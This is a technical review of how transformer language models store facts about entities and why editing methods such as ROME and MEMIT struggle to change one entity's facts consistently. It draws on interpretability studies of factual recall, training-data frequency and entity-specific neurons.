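# How language models store the facts about one entity, and why those facts are hard to rewrite consistently

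## Facts, transformer layers and knowledge editing

A large language model predicts the next piece of a text from the text before it, and doing that well requires facts about the world. The model learns these facts from its training text and stores them in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. The weights contain no readable entry for a fact that someone could look up and correct. Knowledge editing is the attempt to change a chosen fact in a trained model without retraining it from the start. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes such retraining as often prohibitively expensive.

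Suppose a model places Paris in France and Europe and gives French as its language, and someone edits it to place Paris in Japan. The continent and time zone seem to need to change too, because Japan is in Asia and has only one time zone. The edit alone doesn't settle whether the language should change, because the people of a city can go on speaking French after it changes country. The Eiffel Tower should presumably now be in Japan, but the year it opened should stay the same. If the model answers Japan for the country but still answers Europe for the continent, the edit has succeeded but the model now contradicts itself.

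*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced CounterFact, a test set of 21,919 edits built from false statements to which the unedited model gives a low probability. The statements are deliberately implausible because an edit looks easier than it is when the model already gave the new fact a fairly high probability.

### Facts as triples

Researchers write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Paris, country, France). This triple is about the entity Paris, and France is its attribute for the relation "country". The same entity can be the subject of one triple and the object of another, as Paris is in (Eiffel Tower, city, Paris). In *UNIEDIT*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a set of editing tests from Wikidata, a public database of such triples, starting with 113.7 million entities and 12,300 properties (Wikidata's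 name for relations).

Triples are the researchers' notation, while a model processes only text. To query a triple, researchers turn its subject and relation into a prompt, such as "Paris is a city in the country of", and look at which word the model predicts next. A triple also has a direction, which matters for editing. Meng and colleagues found that their edits worked in only one direction. Changing the model's answer for the landmark of Seattle does not change its answer for the location of the Space Needle, so altering both takes two edits.

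### Inside a transformer

Nearly all the models in the editing literature are transformers. A transformer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a vector, a list of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, each of which computes something from it and adds the result back in. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) named this running total the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Whatever one layer adds stays available to later layers unless some layer cancels it.

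Two kinds of component write to the stream. Attention moves information between tokens: it reads from the stream at one position and writes to the stream at another. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron, also called the feed-forward layer) works at each position separately. In symbols, the state $h$ of one token after layer $l$ is

$$h^{(l)} = h^{(l-1)} + a^{(l)} + m^{(l)}$$

where $a$ is the contribution of attention and $m$ that of the MLP. By the count of Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, the MLPs hold about two thirds of a transformer's parameters, which already makes them a natural place to look for facts.

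An MLP does its work in two steps. An input matrix and a simple nonlinear function turn the incoming vector $x$ into a longer hidden activation, and an output matrix turns that activation into the vector that the layer adds to the stream. Leaving out normalisation:

$$k = \sigma(W_{in}\,x), \qquad v = W_{out}\,k$$

The activation $k$ is the key and the output $v$ is the value. (Attention has keys and values of its own. They are a different thing, and the shared names are an accident of history.)

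This is why people call the layer a memory. Suppose that an output matrix stores only two associations, one for Paris and one for Lyon, and that the two keys have length one and stand at right angles. Then

$$W_{out} = v_{Paris}\,k_{Paris}^{\top} + v_{Lyon}\,k_{Lyon}^{\top}$$

and multiplying by the Paris key returns exactly the Paris value, because the Lyon term comes to zero. Real keys overlap, so a real matrix can only store its associations approximately, with some leakage between them. One property survives the move from the toy case to the real one and matters a great deal later: a matrix gives one output for one input. If two facts present the same key, they get the same value.

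The first evidence for reading MLPs this way came from Geva and colleagues, who treated each row of the input matrix as a separate key, one per neuron. They sampled 160 keys from a 16-layer model and collected the 25 text fragments that activated each one most. Graduate students in language processing then looked for what the fragments had in common, and found at least one recognisable pattern for every key. In the lower layers the pattern was often just a shared last word, and in the upper layers it was more often a topic, such as television shows. But a typical input activated hundreds of neurons per layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top prediction differed from the top prediction of every individual neuron. Because the output is a blend, it makes more sense for editing to treat the whole activation as the key, as the definition above does. Meng and colleagues proposed this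 as a hypothesis and tested it by writing new facts into the matrix.

### Why the model must commit at the name

These language models process text from left to right, so attention at each token can draw only on that token and earlier ones. The prompts "Paris is a city in the country of" and "Paris has as its official language" are identical up to and including the word "Paris", so the model's state at "Paris" is also identical in every layer. That state therefore cannot depend on which of the city's attributes the rest of the prompt is about.

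The subject representation is the vector that the model builds at the last token of an entity's name, and later layers read the entity's attributes from it. It has to be the last token because many names span several tokens, and at "Space" the model cannot yet have taken account of "Needle". The model also cannot take account of the text after the name, so whatever the early and middle layers write at the name has to work for every possible continuation.

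The constraint applies only to what comes after the name. In "The official language of Paris is", the relation comes first and can influence the state at "Paris". Meng and colleagues averaged out such influence by placing 50 short random texts before the subject, recording the key each time and taking the mean. The resulting key represents Paris in general and isn't specific to any relation. Duan, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters*, attribute the difficulty of editing several facts about one subject to this choice of key.

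### Ways to change a fact

The oldest method is fine-tuning, ordinary training continued on the new fact. Researchers long treated it as a weak baseline that erases earlier edits and damages the rest of the model. *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) attributes these problems to the practice of finishing training on each edit before starting the next. When the researchers instead cycled repeatedly through all 1,000 edits, as normal training does, the success rate of one fine-tuning method on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model rose from 75.3% to 99.7%.

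Locate-then-edit methods skip the training. They identify the layers that seem to matter for recalling a fact, find a value that would make the model produce the new object, and change the output matrix so that it returns this value for the subject's key.

The third method puts the new fact in the prompt, before the question, and leaves the weights unchanged, so the edit lasts only while the fact is in the prompt. In the best-known version, in-context knowledge editing, the prompt also includes 32 worked examples that show the model when to apply the fact and when to ignore it.

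Most of the evidence on facts that share a subject comes from locate-then-edit methods, though there are other designs, including networks trained to predict the right weight change and add-on memory modules. The locate-then-edit family began with ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which Meng and colleagues introduced along with CounterFact. They deliberately damaged the model's computation, then restored parts of it to see which ones brought a fact back. This pointed to MLPs in the middle layers at the last token of the subject. ROME rewrites one such MLP to change one fact. Its successor MEMIT, which Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues introduced in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022), inserts thousands of facts at once and spreads the change over several layers (six in the model GPT-J). According to *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024), the two methods pursue the same goal,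 and the main difference is that ROME forces the edited weight matrix to return the new value exactly, while MEMIT finds the best compromise across all the edits and the old contents.

Successfully editing a fact at one layer does not show that the model stored the original fact there. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned one layer or module at a time and found that the model could learn the new answers almost perfectly at nearly any location, although how well those answers carried over to other wordings depended on the layer.

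### Scoring an edit

Three measures recur in almost every study. For the Paris edit they come to this:

- Efficacy is whether the edit works on its own prompt. "Paris is a city in the country of" should now give Japan.
- Generalisation is whether it works on other phrasings. "Anyone who lands in Paris has arrived in the country of" should also give Japan.
- Specificity is whether unrelated facts stay put. "Lyon is a city in the country of" should still give France.

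Many papers call the same three criteria reliability, generality and locality. CounterFact scores them leniently, counting an edit as effective if Japan becomes more probable than France, even when another word is more probable than both. Another common test set, zsRE, requires the new object to be the model's top answer.

The table gives the CounterFact scores, in percent, from the ROME and MEMIT papers. The single-edit rows are for GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters), and the 10,000-edit rows are for GPT-J (6 billion).

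| Model and method | Efficacy | Generalisation | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, unedited | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Fine-tuning, one edit | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| ROME, one edit | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |
| GPT-J, unedited | 15.2 | 17.7 | 83.5 |
| ROME, 10,000 edits in turn | 50.2 | 50.4 | 50.2 |
| MEMIT, 10,000 edits together | 98.9 | 88.6 | 73.7 |

ROME's single edits look close to ideal here, but after 10,000 successive edits the model is about as likely to favor the old object as the new one. MEMIT holds up because it computes the edits jointly, but it also breaks down when edits are made one after another. Liu and colleagues report that both MEMIT and AlphaEdit, a newer method designed to protect existing knowledge, fail after 2,000 sequential edits to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

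Specificity can fall even when the weights don't change. Youssef, Seifert and Schlötterer (2026), in *Persuasion Tokens for Editing Factual Knowledge in LLMs*, tested a prompt that contained only the new fact. On Llama 3 it worked every time on the edit's own wording, but specificity fell from 89.4% to 49.4%. Adding the 32 examples brought specificity back up to 84.4%. So at least some spill-over, meaning unintended change to facts that the edit neither targets nor implies, comes from how a model uses a new statement rather than from changes to a weight matrix.

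None of these scores measures the problem in the Paris example. CounterFact's specificity prompts ask about other subjects that shared the old attribute, such as Lyon and Marseille, and not about the language of Paris. Its generalisation prompts only reword the edited fact, so they don't test which continent Paris is in. An edited model can therefore score highly on these measures while placing Paris in Japan, in Europe and on French time. Definitions have since widened. *Towards Reliable, Generalizable, and Specific In-Context Knowledge Editing via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) counts any answer that logically depends on the edited fact as part of generality, which would include the continent.

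The early tests also made few edits to any single entity. Before its large runs, "Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer" (MEMIT) removed conflicting requests, which give one subject two different objects for the same relation. This rule allows pairs such as (Paris, country, Japan) and (Paris, official language, Japanese), which do not conflict in meaning but present the same subject to the same matrix twice. CounterFact contains few such pairs, since its 21,919 records cover 20,391 subjects, or about 1.1 facts per subject.

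## How facts about one entity are grouped in training text

CounterFact has barely more than one fact per subject, but the text that models learn from can group many facts about one subject together. *LMEnt* (Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan et al., 2025) gives the example of the Wikipedia article on Josh Allen, an American football player. Its first two sentences cover his date of birth, nationality, position, team, college team and place in the draft, but they name him only once and then call him "he". A model that trains on this article has to connect some of these facts to a name in the previous sentence.

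### Four quantities that are easy to confuse

Subject-level clustering is the extent to which a text states several relations of one subject in the same passage. A passage here means a stretch of text from a single document, such as a paragraph or a short biography. Let $R_p(s)$ be the set of relations of subject $s$ that passage $p$ states, and let $N(s)$ be the number of passages that state at least one. The clustering of $s$ is then the average number of its relations in such a passage:

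$$c(s) = \frac{1}{N(s)} \sum_{p} |R_p(s)|$$

If every passage states a single fact about the subject, $c(s)$ is 1. The opening of the Josh Allen article, taken alone, gives 6.

Facts per subject, $F(s)$, is the number of different relations of $s$ that the training text states anywhere. A city might have 20 facts, each in a separate document, which makes $F(s)$ 20 but $c(s)$ only 1. The mention count, one of several measures of popularity, is the number of passages that refer to the entity, whether or not they state a fact about it. The last count is the number of facts that have the entity as their object. For example, (Eiffel Tower, city, Paris) raises the mention count of Paris but is a fact about the Eiffel Tower.

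The four are easy to tell apart in a set of biographies that Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, generated for 100,000 invented people. In the simplest version, each person has one biography of six sentences, each stating one fact. The last sentence gives the city where the person's employer has its headquarters. That city is New York for 13.7% of the companies, so New York appears in about 13,700 biographies, none of which is about the city itself.

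| Quantity | One invented person | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Clustering | 6 | none (no passage states a fact about it) |
| Facts per subject | 6 | 0 |
| Passages that mention the entity | 1 | at least about 13,700 |
| Facts with the entity as object | 0 | at least about 13,700 |

These quantities are rarely this easy to separate in real text, because a famous entity tends to have a long article, many mentions and many other entities that point to it.

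They also constrain each other. The average number of passages that state any given fact about $s$ is

$$e(s) = \frac{c(s)\,N(s)}{F(s)}$$

Changing the number of facts about an entity also changes at least one of three other quantities: how often each fact appears, how many passages describe the entity, or how many facts each passage states. For example, if 100 passages each state 6 of a person's 12 facts, a typical fact appears in 50 of them. If the person has 24 facts and there are still 100 passages stating 6 each, a typical fact appears in only 25.

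### Counting mentions in Wikipedia

"Buffalo" can mean a city, a football team or an animal, and a search for "Buffalo Bills" misses sentences that only say "the team". Gottesman and colleagues therefore combined three sources of annotation to find mentions of entities across English Wikipedia. Hyperlinks are the most reliable because human editors add them, but Wikipedia's style guide recommends linking only the first mention in an article. An entity-linking model finds more names and identifies the entity each one refers to. A coreference model groups pronouns and descriptions with the names they stand for, so "the team" counts as a mention of the Buffalo Bills.

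The resulting corpus has 3.6 billion tokens in 10.5 million chunks, with 400 million mentions of more than 7 million entities. The researchers had another language model check samples of the chunks retrieved for each entity. Over 97% concerned the right entity, compared with as few as 27% of those retrieved by a text search that included aliases.

They then trained 12 models on this text, in three sizes from 170 million to 1 billion parameters, for one, two, four or six passes through the data. The training text did not include the annotations, which are used only to look up which entities had appeared by a given point in a model's training.

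The main test was PopQA, a set of questions about some 11,000 entities. The number of chunks that mention both the subject and the answer predicted the largest model's accuracy better than mentions of the subject alone, mentions of the answer alone or Wikipedia page views. The best models correctly answered only 7.4% of the questions overall, but 66% of those whose subject and answer often appear together. So a fact about a famous person can still be rare in the training text, and the model may well be unable to recall it. Facts whose subject and answer often appear together are also harder to override with a new fact in the prompt.

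Christoph, Ploner and colleagues (2025), in *From Data to Knowledge*, found a similar gap in eight small models of four architectures. They counted how many Wikipedia sentences contain both the subject and the object of each fact. On a multiple-choice test, the models correctly answered 79% to 89% of the questions about facts with at least 1,024 such sentences, and 26% to 33% of the rest.

Both of these are counts of pairs, so a sentence that mentions "Paris" and "France" counts the same whether it says that Paris is in France, that Paris is the capital, or that someone left France after a week in Paris. The counts measure only roughly how often a fact appears, and they don't measure the number of facts per subject at all.

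How often a model saw a fact also didn't determine whether it kept that fact. Gottesman and colleagues tested their 1-billion-parameter model every 20,000 training steps and found that it both learned and forgot frequent facts more than rare ones. It forgot 5.2% of the facts in the most frequent group (over 1,000 chunks) and learned 8% of those in the rarest (ten or fewer). Learning peaked between steps 60,000 and 80,000 for the religion relation, and between 80,000 and 100,000 for the country relation. This hints that a model doesn't learn all the facts about an entity at once, even when the text presents them together. The evidence is weak, though, because the comparison is between whole relations, not between facts about the same entities.

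How the text names an entity also seems to matter. Among the most frequent facts, those the model got right had a larger share of training steps in which the text named both subject and answer explicitly, instead of using a pronoun or a description such as "the 47th president". The difference was slight for facts of middling frequency and absent for the rarest, which always appeared with explicit names. This is only a correlation, and the researchers call for experiments that replace the implicit mentions with names. Allen-Zhu and Li had already run a similar experiment with their invented people and found a large effect.

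### Frequent and rare entities

Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026) counted 441 million mentions of China and 6.8 million of Luxembourg in the training corpus of OLMo-2, a family of open language models (*Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*). China is mentioned about 65 times as often, although both countries have the same kinds of basic facts, such as a capital, a currency, a population and a head of government. Luxembourg is still well known by most standards. In Wikipedia, only 0.3% of entities are in the highest of the frequency groups that Gottesman and colleagues use.

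Chan and colleagues studied how this skew affects a model's answers. They asked models which of two countries has the larger area, and identified what best predicted the answer at each stage of training. Early on, the best predictor was which country had appeared more often in the training text. Later, it was which country came first or last in the question. The actual areas became the best predictor only after that, if at all.

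To test whether the skew caused the early preference, the researchers trained 163-million-parameter models on text selected to mention every country roughly equally often. The preference for the more frequent country became much weaker, and the models learned the correct comparison sooner. The researchers note that selecting text this way also changes its subject matter, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the skew. But the early preference also appeared in the largest OLMo-2 model, which has 32 billion parameters and was trained on natural text. It appeared even on tasks where the correct answer is the entity with the smaller value and the more frequent entity is usually wrong. A high mention count can therefore lead a model to name an entity even if the model hasn't learned the attribute being compared.

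How often the training data mentions an entity also correlates with how well a model later learns new facts about it. In *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?*, Mousavi, Alghisi and Riccardi (2026) chose 100 people and places, some frequent and some rare in the training data. For each one, they took the main Wikipedia page and the 99 other pages that mention it most. They continued training three models on the latest revisions of these pages, 9,171 documents in all. After each pass over the documents, they asked the models ten questions per entity and counted an entity as learned if the average score reached 60%.

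The models kept getting better at predicting the text, but their answers did not keep improving. They repeatedly learned and forgot facts about frequent entities, and learned little about rare ones. The text did contain the new facts, because the 7-billion-parameter OLMo model scored 61% on rare entities with the right page in the prompt, against 42% at the best point of its continued training. The gap was smaller for frequent entities, at 64% against 56%. When a 1-billion-parameter Llama model was trained for 100 passes over just the main pages, its recall peaked after three to five passes and then collapsed.

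An entity's own Wikipedia page clusters facts about it about as tightly as any text does, so clustering is evidently not enough to make a model learn them. Why the frequent entities did better is less clear, because they presumably also have longer pages, more facts and more pages that discuss them, and the researchers could not assign frequency at random.

### Biographies of invented people

Using invented people avoids this problem because the researchers decide everything the model reads about them. In Allen-Zhu and Li's data, each person has a unique full name and six attributes: date of birth, birth city, university, major, employer and the employer's city. The first five are random and independent, and the employer determines the sixth. Each sentence uses one of about 50 templates for its attribute.

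The researchers trained a small GPT-2 model from scratch on the biographies alone. They then fine-tuned it on questions about half of the people, such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?", and tested it on questions about the other half. The model had been trained on the biographies of the people in the test but not on any questions about them, so correct answers had to come from what it had stored.

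With one biography per person and the facts always in the same order, the model memorised the text almost perfectly, predicting the first token of each attribute correctly more than 99% of the time. But it answered only 9.7% of the test questions correctly. It did best on the date of birth (33%), which always came straight after the name. Varying the biographies fixed the poor performance on the questions, but using larger models and over a thousand passes through the data did not.

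| Biographies per person | Correct answers on the other half |
|---|---|
| One, in a fixed order | 9.7% |
| One, in a shuffled order | 4.4% |
| Five with different wording, in a fixed order | 41% |
| Five with the same wording, in shuffled orders | 70% |
| Five with different wording, in shuffled orders | 96.6% |

Every row has the same six facts per person, and every biography states all six. Clustering and facts per subject are both 6 in every row, so neither can explain why one model answers a tenth of the questions and another answers nearly all of them.

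The likely reason is that when the order is fixed, the model has to predict only the date of birth from the name alone. The employer comes after the birth date, university and major, which together are enough to identify the person, so the model doesn't need to have the employer available at the name. When the order varies, any of the six facts may come right after the name, so the model has to be able to predict each of them from the name alone.

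Allen-Zhu and Li tested this with probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict an attribute from the model's internal state. They froze the trained model, except for a small adjustment to its input embeddings, and fitted a linear classifier to its final layer. They applied one set of probes at six places in a biography, each just before an attribute appears. When the model had trained on one fixed-order biography per person, the probes predicted the employer with only about 2% accuracy until the word right before it, where accuracy rose to nearly 100%. When it had trained on five reworded and shuffled biographies per person, the probes predicted all six attributes almost perfectly at the first of the six places, before the text had stated any of them.

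A second probe received only the person's name. Its accuracy closely tracked the model's accuracy on questions across all versions of the data. This probe reads the final layer at a marker just after the name, so it does not measure the subject representation in the strict sense. But it shows that the name alone is enough for the model to retrieve the attributes.

Repeating the person's name had a similar effect to changing the order of the facts. When each person had two differently worded biographies, both in the fixed order, the first kind of probe identified the start of the employer's name at the earliest place in 3.0% of cases. This rose to 99.6% when the researchers replaced every pronoun with the full name, so that every fact came right after the name. Previously, only the date of birth did. This is much stronger evidence than the correlation in Wikipedia because the researchers changed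 the naming themselves.

In another version of the data, the order within each of three pairs of facts was fixed (university always came before major, for instance), but the order of the pairs varied. The probes then predicted the second fact of a pair much better once the model had read the first. Some attributes were therefore tied partly to other attributes instead of to the person. This could matter for editing, because ROME and MEMIT compute their key at the subject's name. If a model recalls someone's major through their university, an edit at the name might not change the answer to every prompt. This is a guess, since Allen-Zhu and Li did not edit their models.

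When the researchers mixed questions about half of the people into the original training, the model correctly answered 86.6% of the questions about the others, even though each person had only one biography, with its facts in a fixed order. This limits what one can conclude from the table, because early practice with questions, like varied text, can make the facts accessible.

The other result is that varied biographies of some people improved accuracy on others. The researchers added 100,000 "celebrities" with five varied biographies each, and fine-tuned the model only on questions about the celebrities. Accuracy on the original people, who still had one biography each, rose from 4.4% to 86.8%. Replacing the celebrity biographies with ordinary text from Wikipedia and books did not help, so the model probably learned a way of storing this particular kind of biography. Whether a model ties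 an entity's facts to its name thus depends partly on how the training text treats similar entities. In real corpora, text about well-documented people may help a model tie facts about obscure people to their names.

### When the facts arrive, and what new people do to old facts

Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, adapted the biographies to follow learning step by step. Their model never reads the same biography twice. Each one combines randomly chosen templates in a random order, and the tests use templates that the model has not seen for that person. The baseline is the best that a model could do if it knew how common each attribute value is but knew nothing about individuals. Its loss is the entropy of the values,

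$$H = -\sum_a p(a)\,\log p(a)$$

where $p(a)$ is the share of people with value $a$. A model that does better than this must know something about particular people.

The model reached the baseline quickly, then stayed there for a long time before it started to learn who has which attribute. The length of this plateau grew almost in proportion to the number of people. During the plateau, the model was developing the attention that carries information from the name to the point where it predicts an attribute. Until that attention works, the training signal from a wrong prediction goes mostly to irrelevant words instead of the name. To test this explanation, the researchers restarted training with attention patterns copied from a model that had already left the plateau, and the new model had no plateau.

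They also made exposure uneven, with the person in position $i$ appearing with probability proportional to $1/i^{\alpha}$. With $\alpha = 0$ everyone is equally frequent, and higher values make the people at the top of the list more frequent than the rest. The plateau was shortest for $\alpha$ between 0.6 and 0.8, because the model can develop the attention it needs on a few frequent people and then use it for everyone. After the plateau the skew becomes a disadvantage, since the model learns the rarest people last. Training first on a subset of the people and then on all of them equally worked better than any fixed distribution they tried. Chan and colleagues saw only the disadvantage of skew in their country comparisons, perhaps because that task also requires the model to compare two values.

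In the last experiment, which is the closest to editing, Zucchet and colleagues fine-tuned a trained model on biographies of new people. Within a few hundred steps, its performance on the original people collapsed, while it had learned very little about the new ones. The damage was worse when there were more new people. Mixing the original biographies into the fine-tuning data helped the model recover some of the loss but did not prevent the initial drop. Fine-tuning on a subset of the original people caused no such damage.

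The attention patterns changed very little throughout, which suggests that the old facts were lost in the MLPs. A toy network with a single hidden layer and no attention reproduced the main effects. This is consistent with the view that an MLP stores key-value pairs, and that writing new pairs disturbs the old ones.

The new people each had their own name, so this damage does not depend on a shared subject. Two facts about one person may well interfere more than two facts about different people. But ordinary training on new facts already causes some loss of old ones, so a study of conflicts within one entity needs to compare against that baseline.

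### What the experiments hold fixed

The table lists what each group of researchers varied, and what this meant for the number of facts per subject.

| Study | What the researchers varied | Facts per subject |
|---|---|---|
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Wording, order, naming, number of biographies | Six for everyone |
| Zucchet and colleagues | Number of people, exposure per person, training schedule | Six for everyone |
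| Chan and colleagues | Mentions per entity, share of comparison sentences | Not controlled |
| Mousavi and colleagues | Training method, frequent or rare entities | Not controlled |
| Gottesman and colleagues | Model size, length of training | Not counted |
| Christoph and colleagues | Model size, architecture | Not counted |

None of the six studies varies the number of facts per subject independently. This would be fairly easy with the invented biographies. Some people could have 3 attributes and others 12, with every biography stating all of a person's facts. By the formula for $e(s)$, the number of passages stating each fact would then equal the person's number of biographies, regardless of how many facts the person has. Clustering would still rise with the number of facts, so a second version would have to state the facts one at a time, in separate passages. The researchers could then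 edit one attribute per person and count how many of the others change.

Without such a test, the claim that clustered text makes facts hard to edit is an inference. The experiments with invented people support part of it by showing that, under the right training conditions, a model learns to store many of a person's attributes in a form it can retrieve from the name alone. They don't show whether 12 attributes linked to one name are harder to edit separately than 3.

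## How a model reaches an entity's facts through its name

Allen-Zhu and Li's probes showed that a model can retrieve a person's attributes from the name alone, but not which parts of the model are responsible. Geva, Bastings and colleagues traced the process in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023), and most later work starts from their account.

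### From the name to the answer

Take the prompt "Beats Music is owned by", which the model should complete with "Apple". In outline, recall goes like this:

1. Attention in the early layers gathers the tokens of the name at its last token, "Music".
2. Early MLP layers add information associated with the company to the vector there. The result is the subject representation.
3. Attention carries the relation ("is owned by") to the final token of the prompt.
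4. In later layers, attention at the final token reads from "Music" and brings over the attribute that fits, Apple.

To find out when information reaches the final token, Geva and colleagues stopped that token from attending to the name in a few consecutive layers at a time. In the middle and upper layers, this lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words of the prompt, which express the relation, lowered it by 35% to 45% in earlier layers. Information about the relation therefore reaches the final token before information about the named entity does.

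To see what the subject representation contains, the researchers converted it into scores for every token in the vocabulary, as a model normally does only after its last layer. For the American football player Joe Montana, the 50 highest-scoring tokens included "NFL", "quarterback" and "retired". In the upper layers, close to half of a typical subject's top 50 tokens appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about that subject. In GPT-2 XL, the share was only about 4% when the scores came from the average of the name's input vectors, so most of the information must be added by the layers between the input and the upper layers. Zeroing the output of ten consecutive early MLP layers at the last token of the name reduced the share by about 88%, while doing the same to attention layers reduced it by less than 30%.

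This measure counts related words, whether or not they state facts about the entity. For example, the list for Sukarno, the first president of Indonesia, includes "Thailand" and "Bangkok". The measure shows that the vector at the name holds many associations, but not that it holds every attribute of the entity.

In the last step, attention selects the answer from the subject representation, where the answer ranked only about 1,000th on average just before attention read it out. In 68.2% of queries, the model's answer was the top-scoring word in the output of at least one attention layer at the final token, compared with 31.3% for MLP layers.

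Geva and colleagues also found signs that attention layers store some facts as well as carrying information between tokens. Each attention layer consists of parallel heads that can each attend to different tokens. In 30.2% of the readouts in GPT-2 XL and 39.3% of those in GPT-J, at least one head appeared to store the link between subject and attribute in its weights. These figures are estimates, because the researchers tested the heads on the input vectors of the name's tokens instead of on the full subject representation. But if they are right, some of what a model has learned about an entity lies outside the MLPs that ROME and MEMIT edit.

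### What later experiments confirmed and qualified

*Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) found a similar process in two Gemma 2 models. Attention heads in early layers merged the name into its last token, and heads in later layers moved attributes from there to the end of the prompt.

The readout is less selective than the four steps suggest. In *Summing Up the Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) mainly studied a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model. Because each component adds its output to the residual stream, they could estimate how much each head raises the score of each possible answer, and how much of that effect comes from the name and how much from the relation.

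They found heads that read almost entirely from the name and extract the same attributes whatever the question. On the prompt "Michael Jordan is from the country of", one of these subject heads still substantially raises the score of "basketball". Relation heads read almost entirely from the relation words and raise the scores of many countries, whoever the subject is. Mixed heads do both, and MLP layers also raise many answers of the right type. The correct answer gets the highest total because all of these components raise its score. Suppose that, for "The Colosseum is in the country of", subject heads add two points each to Italy and Rome, and relation heads add two points each to Italy and Spain. Italy wins with four points to two each for Rome and Spain, although neither group of heads gave Italy more points than its other answer.

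If this is right, the model does not look up (Colosseum, country) as a single item. Changing the vector at the name can affect any head that reads from it, including heads unrelated to the edited relation. But the evidence comes from short prompts and a small handwritten dataset, and preliminary results suggest that relation heads depend more on the subject in larger models.

The early steps may also differ between models. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) tested 17 models by adding noise to the name and then restoring one component at a time. In most of the GPT and Llama models, restoring the early MLPs at the last token of the name helped most, as earlier work would predict. In Qwen models, and in DeepSeek models built on them, restoring early attention also had a large effect. The researchers conclude that these models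 store a substantial share of their facts in early attention.

Other tests by Choe and colleagues don't settle whether early attention stores facts. In a small Qwen2.5 model, leaving the most important MLP layers corrupted while restoring the rest reduced recovery by 84%, but doing the same with attention layers reduced it by only 8%. They argue that information can bypass a blocked attention layer. When they zeroed attention in five early layers at once, the subject representation did lose many of its related words. But early attention also combines the tokens of the name, so blocking it could prevent recall even if it stores no facts.

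### Entity cells

In all of these accounts, many neurons contribute to the subject representation. In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) looked for single neurons that each respond to one entity. They call these neurons entity cells, after neuroscience's "grandmother cell", a hypothetical brain cell that responds to one particular person.

The researchers chose 200 popular entities: 82 places, 48 people, 6 organisations and 64 others, mostly films and other works. For each entity, they used prompts that put different attributes before the name, such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The location of Donald Trump". They recorded the activation of every MLP neuron at the last token of the name, and standardised it against the neuron's activations on 399 general prompts. If $z$ is the standardised activation, the stability score of a neuron for an entity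 is

$$S = \frac{(\text{mean of } z)^2}{\text{standard deviation of } z}$$

where both are taken over the prompts about that entity. A neuron whose activation averages 10 with a standard deviation of 0.5 scores 200. If the standard deviation is 5, it scores only 20, and a steady but weak neuron that averages 2 with a standard deviation of 0.5 scores 8. The neuron with the highest score is the candidate entity cell.

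The score is higher for neurons that respond strongly whichever attribute the prompt mentions. It does not measure whether they also respond to other entities, and the researchers used only two prompts per entity, which could make individual results unstable. The evidence therefore depends largely on what happens when the researchers change a neuron's activation.

The clearest results came from the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, numbered from 0. For 99% of the entities, the top neuron was in layers 0 to 5. The researchers then suppressed each neuron by multiplying its activation by progressively lower numbers, down to −3. With the Obama neuron at −3, recall of facts about Obama fell to 0.123, on a scale where 1 is normal, while recall of facts about Donald Trump stayed at 0.996. For 131 of the 200 neurons, suppression substantially damaged recall of the neuron's own entity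 without breaking the model. But a negative multiplier reverses a neuron's output instead of just removing it, so the test is better evidence that these neurons can block recall than that recall normally depends on them.

In the opposite test, Yona and colleagues tried to recover the facts without the name. They replaced the name with "X", as in "Who is the spouse of X?", set the vector at X to an average over many entities, and activated the missing entity's neuron. The model succeeded if its top five predictions included the first token of a correct answer. With the real name in the prompt, it succeeded on 109 of 262 questions about the 131 entities. Activating the right neuron recovered 63.3% of those 109 answers. The average vector alone recovered 1.8%, as did activating another entity's neuron.

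Of the 79 entities, 41 passed with one neuron and 42 with up to five, so using more neurons barely helped. However, the researchers tried nine activation strengths for each entity and reported the best result. The highest strength moved the neuron 200 times as far from its average as the real name does. The researchers acknowledge that choosing the strength separately for each entity could make the results look better than a fixed strength would.

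The same neuron often responded to different forms of a name. Most misspellings and rephrasings of "Barack Obama" gave the same top neuron. "FBI" and its full form also shared a top neuron, as did "Paris" in several languages. Each of these tests used only one entity. In the full list of neurons, Madrid shares its neuron with Atlético de Madrid, Troy with Helen of Troy, and Japan with the Empire of Japan. Both names in each pair end in the same word, so these neurons may be responding partly to that word and not only to the entity.

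The effects were weaker in the other six models, though only slightly in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which is Qwen2.5-7B after further training to follow instructions. The two models had the same top neuron for 190 of the 200 entities, and 123 neurons in the Instruct model passed the suppression test. Qwen3-8B also had its top neurons in early layers, but changing them had less clean effects. The table compares Qwen2.5-7B with the four models from other families, using a looser injection test based on comparing answer probabilities.

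| Model | Neurons that pass suppression, of 200 | Of these, entities that pass injection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 | 75 |
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 5 |
| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 |

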